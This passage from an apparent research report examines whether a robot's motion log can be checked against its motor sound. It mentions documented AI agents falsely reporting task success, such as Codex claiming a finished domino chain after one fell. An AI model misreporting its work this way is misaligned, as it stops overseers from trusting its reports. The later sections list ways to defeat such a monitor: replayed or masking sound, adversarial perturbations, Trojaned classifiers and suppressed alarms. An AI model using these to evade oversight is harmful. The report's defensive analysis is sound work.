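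*WaveVerif* uses a classifier trained on seven kinds of movement, so a monitor would have to translate every log entry into one of the seven. A command to move the hand straight along X is easy to translate. But an arm that reaches across a table for a cup will usually move along all three axes, which makes the movement XYZ. Most other reaches would also be XYZ, including a reach for the wrong cup, so a match between the sound's class and the log's may reveal little about where the arm went.

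A more precise check would predict the sound from the details of the logged motion. *Detecting acoustic reflectors using a robot's ego-noise* (2021) describes earlier steps in this direction using ego-noise, the sound of a robot's own moving parts. One team used predictions of ego-noise to recognise how a robot's speed had changed over time, and another explored whether sound alone could reveal a robot's motion. Such predictions have to suit the machine and its surroundings. *Open-Set Ego-Noise Separation for Legged-Robot Audition via Annotation-Free Adaptation and Pretrained-Model Transfer* (2026) reports that a walking robot's noise changes with its gait and the floor, and describes a fixed, generic model as inadequate for removing that noise accurately.

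For the score, a monitor could use the output of Erdogan and colleagues' neural networks. Each network calculates a number z for every movement, and a function called softmax turns the seven numbers into shares:

share of movement i = e^(z_i) ÷ (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_7))

The shares always add up to 100%, so they only compare the seven movements with one another. If a sound fits the logged movement badly and the other six even worse, the logged movement still gets the largest share, so the monitor can't use that share to measure how well the sound fits.

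The last step needs a threshold, such as an alarm whenever the logged movement's share is below 50%. Erdogan and colleagues did not test one.

### Closed-set accuracy and verification

Erdogan and colleagues write that individual movements "can be validated with over 80% accuracy". This figure is the share of test sounds that received the correct label out of seven. The owner of a monitor needs two other figures, the false alarm rate and the detection rate.

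If a monitor raises an alarm whenever the classifier's label differs from the log, its false alarm rate for each movement is 100% minus the classifier's recall for that movement. Based on the published results, the estimated rates for the deep neural network (DNN) are 1% for X, 5% for XY and 39% for YZ, with an average of about 15%.

The detection rate for false log entries depends on which movement the arm made instead of the logged one. If the arm moved along X when the log recorded Y, the DNN would nearly always detect the mismatch. It would miss more mismatches among XZ, YZ and XYZ, because it often confused those movements with one another.

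All seven classes are movements, so the classifier had no label for a motionless arm or for any other movement. An arm whose motor has lost power does not move, and one with a slipping belt may make a movement unlike any of the seven. Suppose the classifier labelled the background noise around a motionless arm as XYZ. The monitor would then catch a log entry that falsely reported an X movement, but confirm one that falsely reported an XYZ movement. Nobody has published what label these classifiers give to a motionless arm.

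A class for "nothing moved" should be easy to add to a sound classifier. In *Multimodal Detection and Identification of Robot Manipulation Failures*, Inceoglu, Aksoy and Sariel (2023) mention that their earlier program sorted sounds into drops, collisions, the robot's own noise and idleness. A class for "something else moved" would be much harder to add, because nobody can record every possible alternative as training data.

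#### Learning only what is normal

A program can be trained on normal sounds to flag anything unusual. The DCASE Challenge, a competition in sound analysis, tested this on a robotic arm and eight other machines in 2024. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2024 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for each machine, competitors received 1,000 recordings of normal operation, 6 to 10 seconds long. Ten of these came from changed conditions, such as a different speed, load or microphone position. The programs then had to score 200 new recordings, and the rules did not let competitors tune a program to a particular machine.

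The organisers supplied a simple program for comparison. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a sound and then reconstructs it. The network is trained only on normal sounds, so it should reconstruct unusual ones badly. The size of the reconstruction error is the anomaly score.

On the robotic arm, this program did no better than guessing: its area under the ROC curve was 0.51, and guessing gives 0.5. The challenge winner reached 0.73, according to DCASE's published results. It flagged 67% of the abnormal recordings and, judging by its precision, about a third of the normal ones. The organisers also scored performance separately for false alarm rates below 10%, the range in which a useful monitor would have to work. In that range the winner scored 0.55, where guessing again gives about 0.5.

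These programs were designed to detect abnormal machines, not false logs, and the test recordings came with no information about what the arm was doing. A monitor might do better, because it would have the log and its owner could collect more recordings and tune the program to the arm. Still, the results suggest that noticing an unfamiliar sound is much harder than choosing among seven known ones. The task was still difficult in the 2026 challenge, which did not include a robotic arm. The winner scored 70 out of 100 overall and the organisers' program scored 60, according to DCASE's results.

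### Long logs and rare errors

Even a fairly accurate monitor raises many false alarms when a log is long. As an illustration, suppose that a monitor identifies 85% of movements correctly and that its errors are independent. The chance that an honest log of 20 movements matches the sound in full is

0.85^20 ≈ 0.04

Only about 4% of accurate logs would match the sound completely, and the average accurate log would contain three mismatches. For half of accurate logs to match completely, the monitor would have to identify 96.6% of movements correctly. For 99% to match, it would have to identify 99.95% correctly.

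The chance of a full match also depends on which movements the log contains. With the DNN's recall figures, a log of 20 movements along X would match in full 82% of the time, and a log of 20 YZ movements about once in 20,000 times.

A second illustration shows what happens when false entries are rare. Suppose that one logged movement in 1,000 is false, and that the monitor detects 90% of false entries and raises false alarms on 15% of true ones. Out of 100,000 entries, it would produce these results:

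| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 false entries | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 true entries | 14,985 | 84,915 |

Only 90 of the 15,075 alarms, about 0.6%, are real. An operator would have to investigate roughly 170 alarms to find one false entry. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 15% to 0.09%.

The 15% comes from the DNN's average. The other two numbers are assumptions, because nobody has measured how often robots log movements that did not happen or how many of those entries a microphone would catch.

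The same table shows how much agreement between sound and log lowers the chance that an entry is false. Before the check, that chance was 1 in 1,000. If the monitor raises no alarm, the chance falls to about 1 in 8,500. That is a real improvement, but most of the confidence in the entry comes from the assumption that false entries are rare.

The monitor is more useful when somebody already has a reason to doubt an entry. An alarm multiplies the odds that the entry is false by 0.90 ÷ 0.15, or 6, while agreement divides them by 0.85 ÷ 0.10, or 8.5. If an investigator thinks an entry is as likely to be false as true, an alarm raises the probability that it is false from 50% to 86%, and agreement lowers it to about 11%.

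### Judging the log as a whole

A monitor can avoid most of these false alarms by judging all 20 entries together. If it raised an alarm only when at least 10 of them failed to match, then with the same rates of 90% and 15%, an accurate log would set off an alarm about once in 4,000 times. If the whole log were invented and the arm had done something else each time, an average of 18 entries would fail to match, and the monitor would almost certainly raise an alarm.

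Scoring the whole log rarely detects a single false entry. One false entry among 20 raises the expected number of mismatches from 3 to 3.75, and the chance of an alarm stays below 1 in 1,000. The method works well only when a large part of the log is false.

The low false alarm rate also depends on errors being independent, but in practice they are likely to occur together, because a fan that starts up near the microphone can affect every later entry. A job may also consist mostly of movements that the classifier often misidentifies. With the DNN's recall of 61% for YZ, an accurate log of 20 YZ movements would average about eight mismatches and set off the alarm more than one time in five. A better score would give more weight to mismatches on movements that the classifier rarely gets wrong.

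If the arm makes a movement that the log omits, a program that pairs movements with entries in order will match all the later ones wrongly. The resulting mismatches might help to expose the omission, but they would no longer show which entry was wrong.

Longer recordings have not made the published classifiers much more accurate. In *WaveVerif*, the DNN did about as well on whole tasks as on single movements.

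### A true movement and a failed task

A perfect match between sound and log would be good evidence that the arm moved as recorded, at least as far as the monitor can distinguish between movements. It would also suggest that the software had sent a command to move, though not necessarily the one the operator wanted. It would provide little evidence that the task had succeeded.

The documented errors of AI agents mostly concern whether the task succeeded. π0 moved the arm towards the box with nothing in the gripper. Codex moved the dominoes but reported a finished chain although one had fallen. Checking only the sound of the motors would have revealed neither error, because the robot had really moved in both cases.

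Bai and colleagues' experiments suggest that checking a robot's movements would do little to reduce false claims of success. Their agents still claimed success after most of their failures, even when software reported which grasps and placements had failed. A monitor that records only motor sound would have less information than that software, because it could not detect whether the gripper was holding anything.

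An arm that closes its gripper on air may sound much like one that grips a cup, because the gripper's motor is small and a plastic cup weighs little. The sounds should differ somewhat, since a cup stops the fingers early and a heavy cup makes the arm's motors work harder. Shah found that the uArm's suction pump sounded the same whether or not it was lifting an object. Neither study of the uArm compared successful grasps with failed ones.

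### Listening for contact

Sound can still provide evidence about the outcome if the microphone picks up the objects as well as the motors. A dropped cup hits the table, and spilled pasta rattles.

Inceoglu, Aksoy and colleagues (2020) tested this in *FINO-Net* with Baxter, a two-armed humanoid robot with a camera on its head and a microphone on its lower torso. They recorded 229 attempts to push, pick and place, pour, put an object in a container or stack one object on another. The robot failed in 147 of them, for example by dropping the object, knocking into another or spilling what it was pouring. They trained a neural network to classify each attempt as a success or failure from colour images, depth images, sound or a combination of these.

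In 2023, Inceoglu and colleagues repeated the test with 324 recordings, 173 of them failures. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in a single figure:

| Input | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 88% | 66% |
| Colour and depth images | 89% | 77% |
| Sound and images | 99% | 87% |

In both years, adding sound to the images raised the score by about 10 percentage points. The 2020 figures are consistent with a test of 72 recordings in which the network classified 63 correctly from sound, 64 from images and 71 from both. The sound evidently revealed failures that the images did not. The team explains that a falling object abruptly changes the sound, while the network receives only eight images from each attempt and can miss the moment when something goes wrong.

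Sound alone did much worse in the 2023 study than in the 2020 one. The 2023 network was right about 65% of the time with sound alone, while a program that always answered "failure" would have been right for 53% of the whole collection. The larger collection in 2023 may have been harder, but the team also tested more strictly. It used a separate set of recordings to choose the best version of each network, whereas the 2020 paper reports the highest scores and mentions no such set.

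Few of these failures resemble a gripper closing on air. Of the 172 failures that Inceoglu and colleagues break down by type, 77 are collisions and only 22 are "misses", in which the robot fails to touch or grasp the object because the arm was badly aligned. They do not give separate results for detecting misses by sound. A miss may be noticeable only because an expected noise is absent, whereas a collision adds an unexpected noise.

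Contact noises can also be misleading. Most contact makes a noise whether or not the action succeeds, as Inceoglu and colleagues note, giving the example of pouring pasta into a pan. In one demonstration, the robot successfully put an object in a container, but two containers knocked together on the way. The network that used both sound and images misclassified this as a failure, while the network that used only images classified it correctly.

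#### Microphones in the gripper

A microphone inside the gripper is closer to the contact and picks up vibrations through the material. *MicCheck* (2025) used an inexpensive clip-on microphone, padded with foam, and gave its signal to a learned policy. The robot succeeded at picking up a container and pouring from it in 8 of 10 attempts with sound and images, and in 4 of 10 with images alone. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. Sound worked best where contact made a clear, repeatable noise. For example, the robot unplugged a connector successfully every time. It was less successful at sorting objects by whether they made a sound, with success rates of 70% for those that did and 60% for those that did not.

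Other researchers listen for an object slipping in the robot's grip. *A-SLIP* (2026) describes earlier work in which microphones detected the start of a slip despite the robot's noise, although most acoustic methods could only detect whether something was slipping. Its own design puts microphones behind textured silicone pads, which vibrate as the object slides across them. It also estimates the slip's direction and size. Detecting a slip would give a monitor useful evidence that the gripper had been holding something and had begun to lose it.

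These systems usually use sound to help the robot do its task, not to let an outsider check its report. *Audio-VLA* (2025) adds contact sound to a vision-language-action model to help it decide what to do next. Models that rely on cameras alone often start a task properly but fail at contact, when the arm blocks the view. A higher success rate does not show how often the same sound would reveal a failure to an independent observer.

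*Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* (2026) points out that brief contact sounds tend to occur just when the robot's own motors are loud. It adds that many robot policies carry out several movements before taking in new information, so they can miss a short sound. A separate recorder would avoid that gap by running continuously, but a microphone inside the gripper would need its own cable or radio link to the recorder to stay independent of the controller.

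## Noise, quiet motors and changes of machine

Checking a robot's log against its sound can fail even when nobody is trying to defeat the check. A ventilation fan may drown out the motors, or the arm may sound different because it is carrying a heavier load than it did when the classifier was trained.

### Signal-to-noise ratio

How well a recording reveals a robot's movements depends on how loud the robot is compared with everything else the microphone picks up. The signal-to-noise ratio expresses this in decibels:

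signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀(power of the robot's sound ÷ power of the background sound)

At 0 decibels, the robot's sound and the background noise have equal power. Each increase of 10 decibels multiplies the ratio between them by ten, so at 20 decibels the robot's sound has 100 times the power of the background, and at −10 decibels it has a tenth.

In open space, sound spreads out in all directions and its level falls with distance:

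level at distance d = level at distance d₀ − 20 × log₁₀(d ÷ d₀)

Suppose a small arm produces 50 decibels at 30 cm. At 1 m, its level is 50 − 20 × log₁₀(100 ÷ 30), or about 39.5 decibels. The background comes from all around, so moving the microphone away from the arm hardly changes it. The table shows the resulting ratios for a fairly quiet room with a background of 40 decibels and a factory with one of 80:

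| Distance | Arm's level | Ratio in the room | Ratio in the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 50 dB | 10 dB | −30 dB |
| 60 cm | 44 dB | 4 dB | −36 dB |
| 1 m | 39.5 dB | −0.5 dB | −40.5 dB |
| 3 m | 30 dB | −10 dB | −50 dB |

According to *Occupational Noise Exposure*, guidance from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, sound levels fall by up to 6 decibels each time the distance from the source doubles, depending on conditions. The drop is usually smaller indoors because the walls reflect sound. These reflections keep the robot audible further away, but they also arrive late and blur the sound of one movement into the next.

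A program can sometimes recognise a sound even when the signal-to-noise ratio is below zero decibels. Motors concentrate much of their sound at a few frequencies, while a ventilation fan spreads its noise over many. If the background noise is spread evenly from 100 to 10,000 hertz, analysing only a 100-hertz band around a motor's tone removes about 99% of the noise, which raises the ratio by up to 20 decibels. However, this requires predicting the tone's frequency, which changes with the motor's speed. Simple filters did not improve recognition in either study of the uArm.

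### Monitoring in factory noise

The acoustic check that Bayens and colleagues built for 3D printers did no better than guessing in a noisy workshop, but other systems have worked in louder places. Deschênes, Georges and colleagues (2025), in *Planing It by Ear*, recorded about 21 hours of sound from an industrial wood planer in a working mill. They trained several programs on normal operation and tested them on 3,235 ten-second recordings, in which an expert had found 105 anomalies, mostly uneven, thick or stuck boards.

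The best network reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.875, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A simple autoencoder like the one the DCASE organisers supplied in 2024 reached only 0.520 on the same recordings. Two of the networks could find a fifth of the anomalies without any false alarms, which would be useful to a mill despite the anomalies they missed.

The planer probably had two advantages over a small robot arm. It is a powerful machine that should be among the loudest things near the microphone, and it does the same job all day.

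The organisers of the 2026 DCASE Challenge added a second microphone to make noise easier to remove. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) describes how they recorded noise in factories and suburbs and played it through loudspeakers in a laboratory. One microphone was near the machine and the other was further away. The far microphone picks up more noise relative to the machine's sound, so a program can use its recording to identify the background noise in the near microphone's recording.

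Detection remained difficult even with the second recording. The organisers' program did not use that recording and ranked 68th in DCASE's results, above more than 100 of the submitted systems. The winning system's area under the curve ranged from 0.68 for an electric toothbrush to 0.89 for a machine that blows and collects dust, and was 0.70 for a sander. At its chosen threshold, it flagged 46% of the abnormal sander recordings and, judging by its precision, about 19% of the normal ones.

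### Several machines at once

Filtering by frequency helps little when the background noise comes from other robots with the same motors. Suppose two identical arms stand side by side, and the first arm's log records a movement that only the second made. A single microphone halfway between them would pick up the expected sound, and the monitor would confirm a false entry.

Wilkinghoff, Imoto and Tan (2026), in *How Much Does Machine Identity Matter in Anomalous Sound Detection*, studied an easier version of this problem. They pooled test recordings of 7 to 21 machines from five editions of the DCASE Challenge and ran the programs without labels showing which machine was in each recording. Programs with a separate model of normal sound for each machine compared each recording with all of the models and used the best match.

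Programs that had learned to tell the machines apart lost very little performance. The best one's average area under the curve fell from 0.708 to 0.704. An autoencoder trained separately for each machine dropped from 0.567 to 0.554, so it lost about a fifth of its small advantage over guessing. But each recording contained only one machine. Factories normally run several machines at the same time, and Wilkinghoff and colleagues leave that case to future work.

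A directional microphone may help. *Quantum Kernel Anomaly Detection Using AR-Derived Features from Non-Contact Acoustic Monitoring* (2025) describes a test in a room laid out like a factory, with a rubber belt machine running in the background. The microphone mainly picked up the machine it pointed at. For one machine, normal and abnormal operation produced clearly different sound levels at distances of up to 1 m. Two arms sharing a workbench would be harder to separate this way than machines several metres apart.

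### Motors designed to be quiet

Home robots are hard to check by sound because their makers try to keep them quiet. NEO, a humanoid that uses an AI model to do household chores, has a noise level of 22 decibels, according to its maker's launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025). The company says this is quieter than a refrigerator, but does not state the measurement distance or what the robot was doing. If the figure applies at 1 m, NEO would be 8 decibels below the background noise in a quiet room at 30 decibels. NEO also has speakers for conversation and music, which could drown out its motors.

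There appears to be no published test of acoustic checking on a robot this quiet, but researchers have tested eavesdropping on quiet 3D printers. In *Side-Channel Attacks Survive Noise Cancellation in 3D Printers*, Yocam, Flack and colleagues analysed public recordings from two Bambu Lab printers, the P1P and the A1 Mini. Both printers adjust the current to their motors to suppress the frequencies at which they resonate. The team found no evidence that the manufacturer intended this as a security measure.

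The collection contains 144 recordings of 12 objects, with six recordings of each object on each printer. A classifier had to name the object, so guessing would be right 8.33% of the time. Its accuracy depended on how much of the print it heard:

| Sound used | Objects identified |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 6.94% |
| 30 seconds | 11.11% |
| 60 seconds | 27.08% |
| Eight 30-second samples spread over the print | 40.28% |

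The result for 30 seconds is 16 correct answers out of 144. Guessing would give 12 on average, so the result could easily be luck. The result for 60 seconds is well above guessing.

The data collected by Yocam and colleagues can't support their conclusion that noise cancellation makes an eavesdropper listen for longer, because every printer in the collection has the feature and none has a setting to turn it off. They found that the sound level at the motors' resonant frequencies rose by only 4.92 decibels during printing, relative to higher frequencies. Noise cancellation could explain the small rise, but so could motors that were already quiet or a microphone placed far away. The collection does not document the microphone's distance.

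The need for a long recording, whatever its cause, could be a serious problem with robots. A print lasts minutes or hours, but a robot arm may complete a logged movement in a second.

### The duration baseline

The classifier was most accurate when it used only the length of each recording and none of the sound, identifying 63.89% of the objects. The recordings lasted from 88 seconds to more than three hours, and their lengths closely followed the print times estimated from the G-code. Anyone could get these lengths by noting when each print started and stopped.

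Among the objects that took longest to print, the classifier identified 95.83% from length alone, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding features of the sound lowered this to 56.25%. These features did not correct any of the mistakes it made using length alone, and they probably made it rely less on length.

The length of the prints may also have contributed to the 40.28% in the table. The position of the eight samples depends on how long the print lasts, and a print shorter than four minutes is too short for eight separate half-minute samples. When Yocam and colleagues took the same minute from each of the longer prints, the classifier identified 31.25% of the objects, which is not clearly better than the 25% expected from guessing. The 27.08% from 60 seconds of sound is more convincing, because even the shortest recording was at least a minute long.

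Vibration sensors gave firmer evidence that the movements themselves leave a trace. The classifier identified 45.83% of the objects from equally long stretches of vibration data from the longer prints.

In verification, a high score may show that a program can tell how long a job took, not what the machine did. A duration baseline, which is a classifier trained on duration alone and tested on the same recordings, helps to separate the two. Researchers publish its accuracy next to the accuracy from sound, and only the difference is evidence that the sound added information beyond duration. Yocam and colleagues list nine earlier studies of eavesdropping on 3D printers, none of which controlled for duration.

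#### The robot-arm studies

Neither Shah and colleagues nor Erdogan and colleagues report how accurately tasks could be classified by duration alone. This makes the 2022 study's whole-task results harder to interpret. The network recognised pick-and-place and packing almost perfectly but could not distinguish pushes from pulls. A classifier given only each task's duration might produce the same results if pushes and pulls took about as long as each other and the other two tasks had distinctive lengths. The network did not receive durations directly, but if the recordings included some quiet before and after each task, that quiet would have made up a smaller share of the averages for longer tasks. The paper doesn't give the tasks' durations, so readers can't check this explanation.

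Duration could also help identify single movements. If a command moves the hand 1 mm along each of two axes, the hand travels about 1.4 mm, and with three axes it travels about 1.7 mm. At the same speed, these movements take about 1.4 and 1.7 times as long as a 1 mm movement along one axis. If the experiments used commands of this kind, a classifier using only duration could sort the seven movements into three groups, by number of axes, and would identify about 43% of them if all seven were equally common, compared with 14% for guessing.

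Duration can't explain all of the results, because the classifiers in *WaveVerif* rarely confused movements along X and Y, which would take equally long. But 43% would be a fairer baseline than 14% for judging the published accuracies.

#### When timing is useful

A monitor can still use timing. NSYNC detected every sabotaged print in its tests from changes in timing alone. A robot's monitor could compare when motor sound starts and stops with the times in the log, which might expose an entry for a movement that never happened. This check would be simpler than recognising movements, and it might work on a machine the monitor has no earlier recordings of. But it would miss a push logged as a pull if the two took the same time.

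### Privacy protection

Some owners want their machines' sound to reveal less. *QuietPrint* (Ghazi Asgar and Reddy, 2026) protects 3D-printed designs from eavesdroppers by adding movements to the G-code that take the print head beyond the object's outline, so the sound suggests a different shape. In one example, this concealed the teeth of a key but added 143 seconds (55%) to a print of about 258 seconds. The method needs no extra hardware, unlike masking the sound with a loudspeaker.

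Their experiments also show why quieter motors alone may not protect a design. The cooling fan on their printer's moving head sounded louder as it approached the microphone, and its loudness alone was enough to track the head from side to side. A fan in a robot's moving arm might similarly reveal the arm's position, but a fan in a fixed base would only add noise.

This kind of protection also weakens a monitor that tries to work out from the sound what the machine made. If the monitor has only the original design, a correct print will seem wrong. A monitor that has the altered G-code can still check whether the head followed it, because the head actually makes the extra movements and they produce sound.

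Even then, the monitor would have trouble telling which movements deposited plastic. Ghazi Asgar and Reddy trained a program to find where the head switched from printing to an added movement, and its predictions were only weakly related to the true positions. That helps privacy but makes it harder to check that the printer deposited plastic where it should have. The fingerprint Belikovetsky and colleagues used had a similar weakness even on an unprotected printer.

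The same conflict could arise with robots. A hospital might want an independent record of what a surgical robot did, but not want a phone in the operating theatre to reveal which procedure the robot is performing. A microphone inside a soundproof enclosure could meet both needs, as long as the hospital kept the recordings secure.

### Changes in speed, load and wear

A classifier can also fail because the machine's normal sound has changed. The DCASE Challenge tests for this with recordings from changed conditions, of which competitors receive only 10 per machine for training. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for the organisers' simple autoencoder, from the 2026 description and from Nishida, Harada and colleagues (2025), in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2*:

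| Machine | Usual conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fan (2025) | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Gearbox (2025) | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Valve (2025) | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Toy car (2026) | 0.76 | 0.38 |

A value below 0.5 is worse than guessing. For the fan and the toy car, the program usually rated a normal sound from the changed conditions as more suspicious than a real fault. An operator would have received false alarms about healthy machines and missed real faults. Some changes do no harm, as the valve results show. The best competitors did better than this program overall.

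A machine that runs one job rarely changes speed or load, and its owner can plan for those changes. An AI-controlled robot may lift an empty cup and then a full saucepan, so its load and speed change during ordinary work. A monitor would need training recordings that cover this range, or a way to predict how each load alters the sound. Neither study of the uArm tested whether a classifier trained on an unloaded arm still recognises its movements when the arm carries something.

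Wear changes the sound gradually, and even the wood planer recordings show little about it. Deschênes and colleagues made their training recordings shortly after the mill had sharpened the knives or changed the cutting heads, and each of the two test days began with new heads. The results therefore don't show how well the networks would perform after weeks of use.

Regularly retraining a monitor on recent recordings would reduce false alarms as the machine aged, but the monitor could then miss a fault that developed slowly, because the recordings would include the sound of the fault. Occasionally comparing new recordings with the original ones would make such a gradual change easier to notice.

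### Moving to another machine

Yocam and colleagues also tested whether a classifier trained on vibration, rather than sound, from one printer would work on the other. Accuracy was 8.33% in one direction and 13.89% in the other, no better than expected from guessing.

The A1 Mini moves the bed on which the object stands, while the P1P moves its print head in both horizontal directions. When the team trained and tested the classifier on the same printer, it identified 36.11% of the objects from vibration on the P1P but only 13.89% on the A1 Mini, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. A classifier that has learned almost nothing about its own printer can't be expected to work on another, so the weak signal on the A1 Mini partly explains the failed transfer. The test doesn't show whether a classifier would transfer between two printers of the same model.

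In the keyboard and dot-matrix printer experiments, which used sound, accuracy on a second machine of the same type fell steeply for the keyboards but only slightly for the printers. The size of the loss is therefore hard to predict, so a warehouse with 50 identical arms might have to record and test each one separately, and repeat the work whenever a technician replaced a motor or moved an arm to a different table.

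## Spoofed sound, manipulated classifiers and available protections

An acoustic check faces a harder test when somebody wants it to fail. Such an adaptive adversary could be an intruder in the robot's software or a person with access to the room. The check rests on five assumptions, and each can fail in its own way:

| Assumption | How it can fail | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| The sound comes from this robot, now | Played-back or masking sound | No loudspeakers under the controller's command; unpredictable test movements |
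| The microphone records it faithfully | Somebody moves, covers or interferes with the microphone | Restricted access; a second microphone; regular test sounds |
| The reference data are clean | The reference machine or the training data were already compromised | Physical inspection; signed recordings |
| Only the robot's movements determine the classifier's output | Small deliberate changes to the sound alter the label | Training on altered sounds; simple checks that need no classifier |
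| The verdict reaches a person unaltered | Somebody changes or suppresses the alarm | A separate computer with its own alarm |

### Sound from another source

Stuxnet hid one of its attacks by replaying normal sensor values. Rott and Salinas Monroy, in *Power-Based Intrusion Detection for Additive Manufacturing* (2021), assume that someone sabotaging a 3D printer could do the same with the printer's sensor data. An attacker needs only software access to replay data, but needs a sound source near the microphone to replay sound. The replayed sound also adds to the robot's real noise without removing it.

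Researchers have studied masking sound mainly as a way to protect privacy. Wang and colleagues describe how Hojjati's team played recordings of similar but flawed jobs while a machine was working, which made it harder for an eavesdropper to pick out the real sound and reconstruct the object's exact dimensions. The same effect would hinder a monitor, but it appears that no one has published a measurement of how much.

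Wang and colleagues also point out that several microphones together may be able to separate sounds by where they come from. This is a weakness of masking for someone trying to hide a design, but it helps the owner of a monitor, who can place microphones openly around the robot.

When noise masks the robot's sound, a monitor can avoid a false "all clear" by reporting that the recording is too noisy to judge. Its owner can treat that report as a failed check. The closed-set classifiers in the two uArm studies had no such output.

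Confirming that a sound is live rather than recorded is harder. Computer security systems usually guard against replayed messages by making an unpredictable request. A robot's owner could similarly request a short, random movement between tasks and listen for it immediately, since an old recording would be unlikely to contain the right movement at the right moment. No published study appears to have tested this on a robot, and the check would confirm only the requested movement, not the task before it.

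This assumption is harder to defend for a robot with loudspeakers, such as NEO, because the robot's own software presumably controls them. Even the fingerprint check for 3D prints relies on beeps from the printer.

### Interference with the microphone

A microphone can give a misleading recording even when the robot has no fault, for example if somebody bumps it, covers it or changes its recording level. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, warn that a sound classifier that is accurate on carefully prepared data can still become unstable when the microphone's level changes or the sensor drifts.

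Deliberate interference is an established attack on other devices. Wang and colleagues use "signal injection" for attacks that send a signal into a device instead of listening to it, and their examples are attacks on voice assistants. Shah cites work on disrupting the sensors that robots use to detect people and obstacles. Neither concerns a microphone that checks a robot's log, but such a microphone is also a sensor and could have similar weaknesses.

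The owner's simplest protections are to fix the microphone in place, restrict access to it and play a known sound at intervals to confirm that it still records properly. A second microphone also helps, because interference with one should make the two recordings inconsistent.

The DCASE Challenge offers some evidence on how to use extra recordings to deal with ordinary noise, but it did not include anyone trying to mislead the microphones. Nishida and colleagues explain that the 2025 edition supplied recordings of either the machine alone or the background noise alone, which an owner can make only by stopping the noise or the machine. Because that is not always possible, the 2026 edition used two microphones instead. A robot usually stands still between tasks, so its monitor could record the background regularly and detect when the microphone no longer picks it up as before.

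### Compromised reference data

If a robot's software is already compromised when its owner records the reference data, the monitor learns the wrong behaviour as normal. For 3D prints, Rott and Salinas Monroy, like Belikovetsky and colleagues, rely on destructive tests of finished objects to make sure the data are clean.

A robot's movement leaves no object to inspect afterwards, so somebody would have to measure where the arm went during each training movement, for example with a camera or a ruler that doesn't depend on the controller. If the training labels come only from the controller's commands, the classifier learns to associate each command with the sound of whatever the arm actually did. A digital signature can later show that nobody has changed the recordings, but not that they were correct when they were made.

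The trained classifier can also contain a Trojan, a hidden rule that somebody has built into a neural network so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. *MDTD* (2023), short for Multi Domain Trojan Detector, presents a method for finding such triggers and tests it on spoken commands as well as images. The paper reports that an opponent who knew about the detector weakened it more for sound than for images, with hardly any loss in the network's ordinary accuracy.

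That result concerns speech, and there appears to be no published case of a Trojan in a machine monitor. Still, the result suggests that owners should not rely on finding a Trojan afterwards. They can avoid much of the problem by training the classifier on their own recordings, on a computer the robot cannot reach.

### Deliberate changes that mislead a classifier

A classifier can be wrong even if the microphone and the training data are reliable. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that greatly changes a classifier's output. Researchers first studied these changes in images and later showed that they can also mislead speech recognition systems.

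How much an intruder can do depends on what they can change. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (2024) distinguishes logical access, the ability to edit the classifier's input directly, from physical access, the ability to change only the sensor's surroundings. An intruder who controls the robot but cannot reach the monitor has physical access at most. If the recording passes through a computer the intruder also controls, they have logical access and could replace the whole recording instead of subtly altering it.

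#### Training on altered sounds

The most common protection is adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered examples. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) found that it made birdsong classifiers more resistant to the attacks tested and more accurate on unaltered recordings. According to the paper, the method may work differently for faults in industrial machines, which need separate study.

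Adversarial training can also give narrow protection. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection* (2022), a paper on detecting fake speech, notes that the standard procedure makes a network resistant to one particular attack. The researchers therefore developed a version that tracks which attacks the network handles worst during training. Even then, the network trains only on the attacks its developers include.

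#### Guarantees and their size

Park and colleagues studied a protection that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to a recording many times, classifies each noisy copy and chooses the most common label. If that label wins more than half of the copies, no alteration smaller than a certain size R can change the result:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the added noise and p is a cautious estimate of the share of copies that get the winning label. The function Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2.

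Park and colleagues classified 10,000 noisy copies of each recording. Even if all 10,000 get the same label, the cautious estimate is about 99.93%, and Φ⁻¹(0.9993) is about 3.2. At the strongest noise they used, σ = 0.02, R can therefore be at most 0.064, and the median recording reached that limit.

Interpreting R requires comparing it with the strength of the recording. For spoken keywords, the median guarantee covered alterations 66 decibels weaker than the recording, or about one four-millionth of its energy. For everyday sounds, the figure was 73 decibels, or about one twenty-millionth. A small robot arm in a quiet room may be only 10 decibels louder than the background, so these guarantees cover only changes far smaller than ordinary room noise. The classifier may well handle larger changes, but this isn't guaranteed.

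The guarantee also means only that the label will stay the same, so the label may still be wrong. With the strongest noise, 92.1% of keywords and 65.5% of everyday sounds received both the correct label and a guarantee, however small. If the program adds the noise to features it has extracted from the sound, the guarantee applies to changes in those features and can't be converted directly into a guarantee about the sound.

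Park and colleagues mention factory machines as a reason for their work, but they tested none. The evidence on fooling sound classifiers, and on protecting them, comes from speech, birdsong and everyday sounds. Designers of robot monitors should therefore expect that their classifiers can be fooled, but the evidence gives no estimate of how often an attack on a robot monitor would succeed.

A designer can also rely less on the classifier by comparing motor timing with the log, since a change that confuses the classifier might not affect the timing.

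### From the monitor to a person

If the same computer controls a printer and collects the measurements that would reveal sabotage, an intruder who alters the printer's instructions might also be able to delete the alarm. Rott and Salinas Monroy used one computer for both tasks in their experiments for convenience, but they say that the two computers would be separate in practice.

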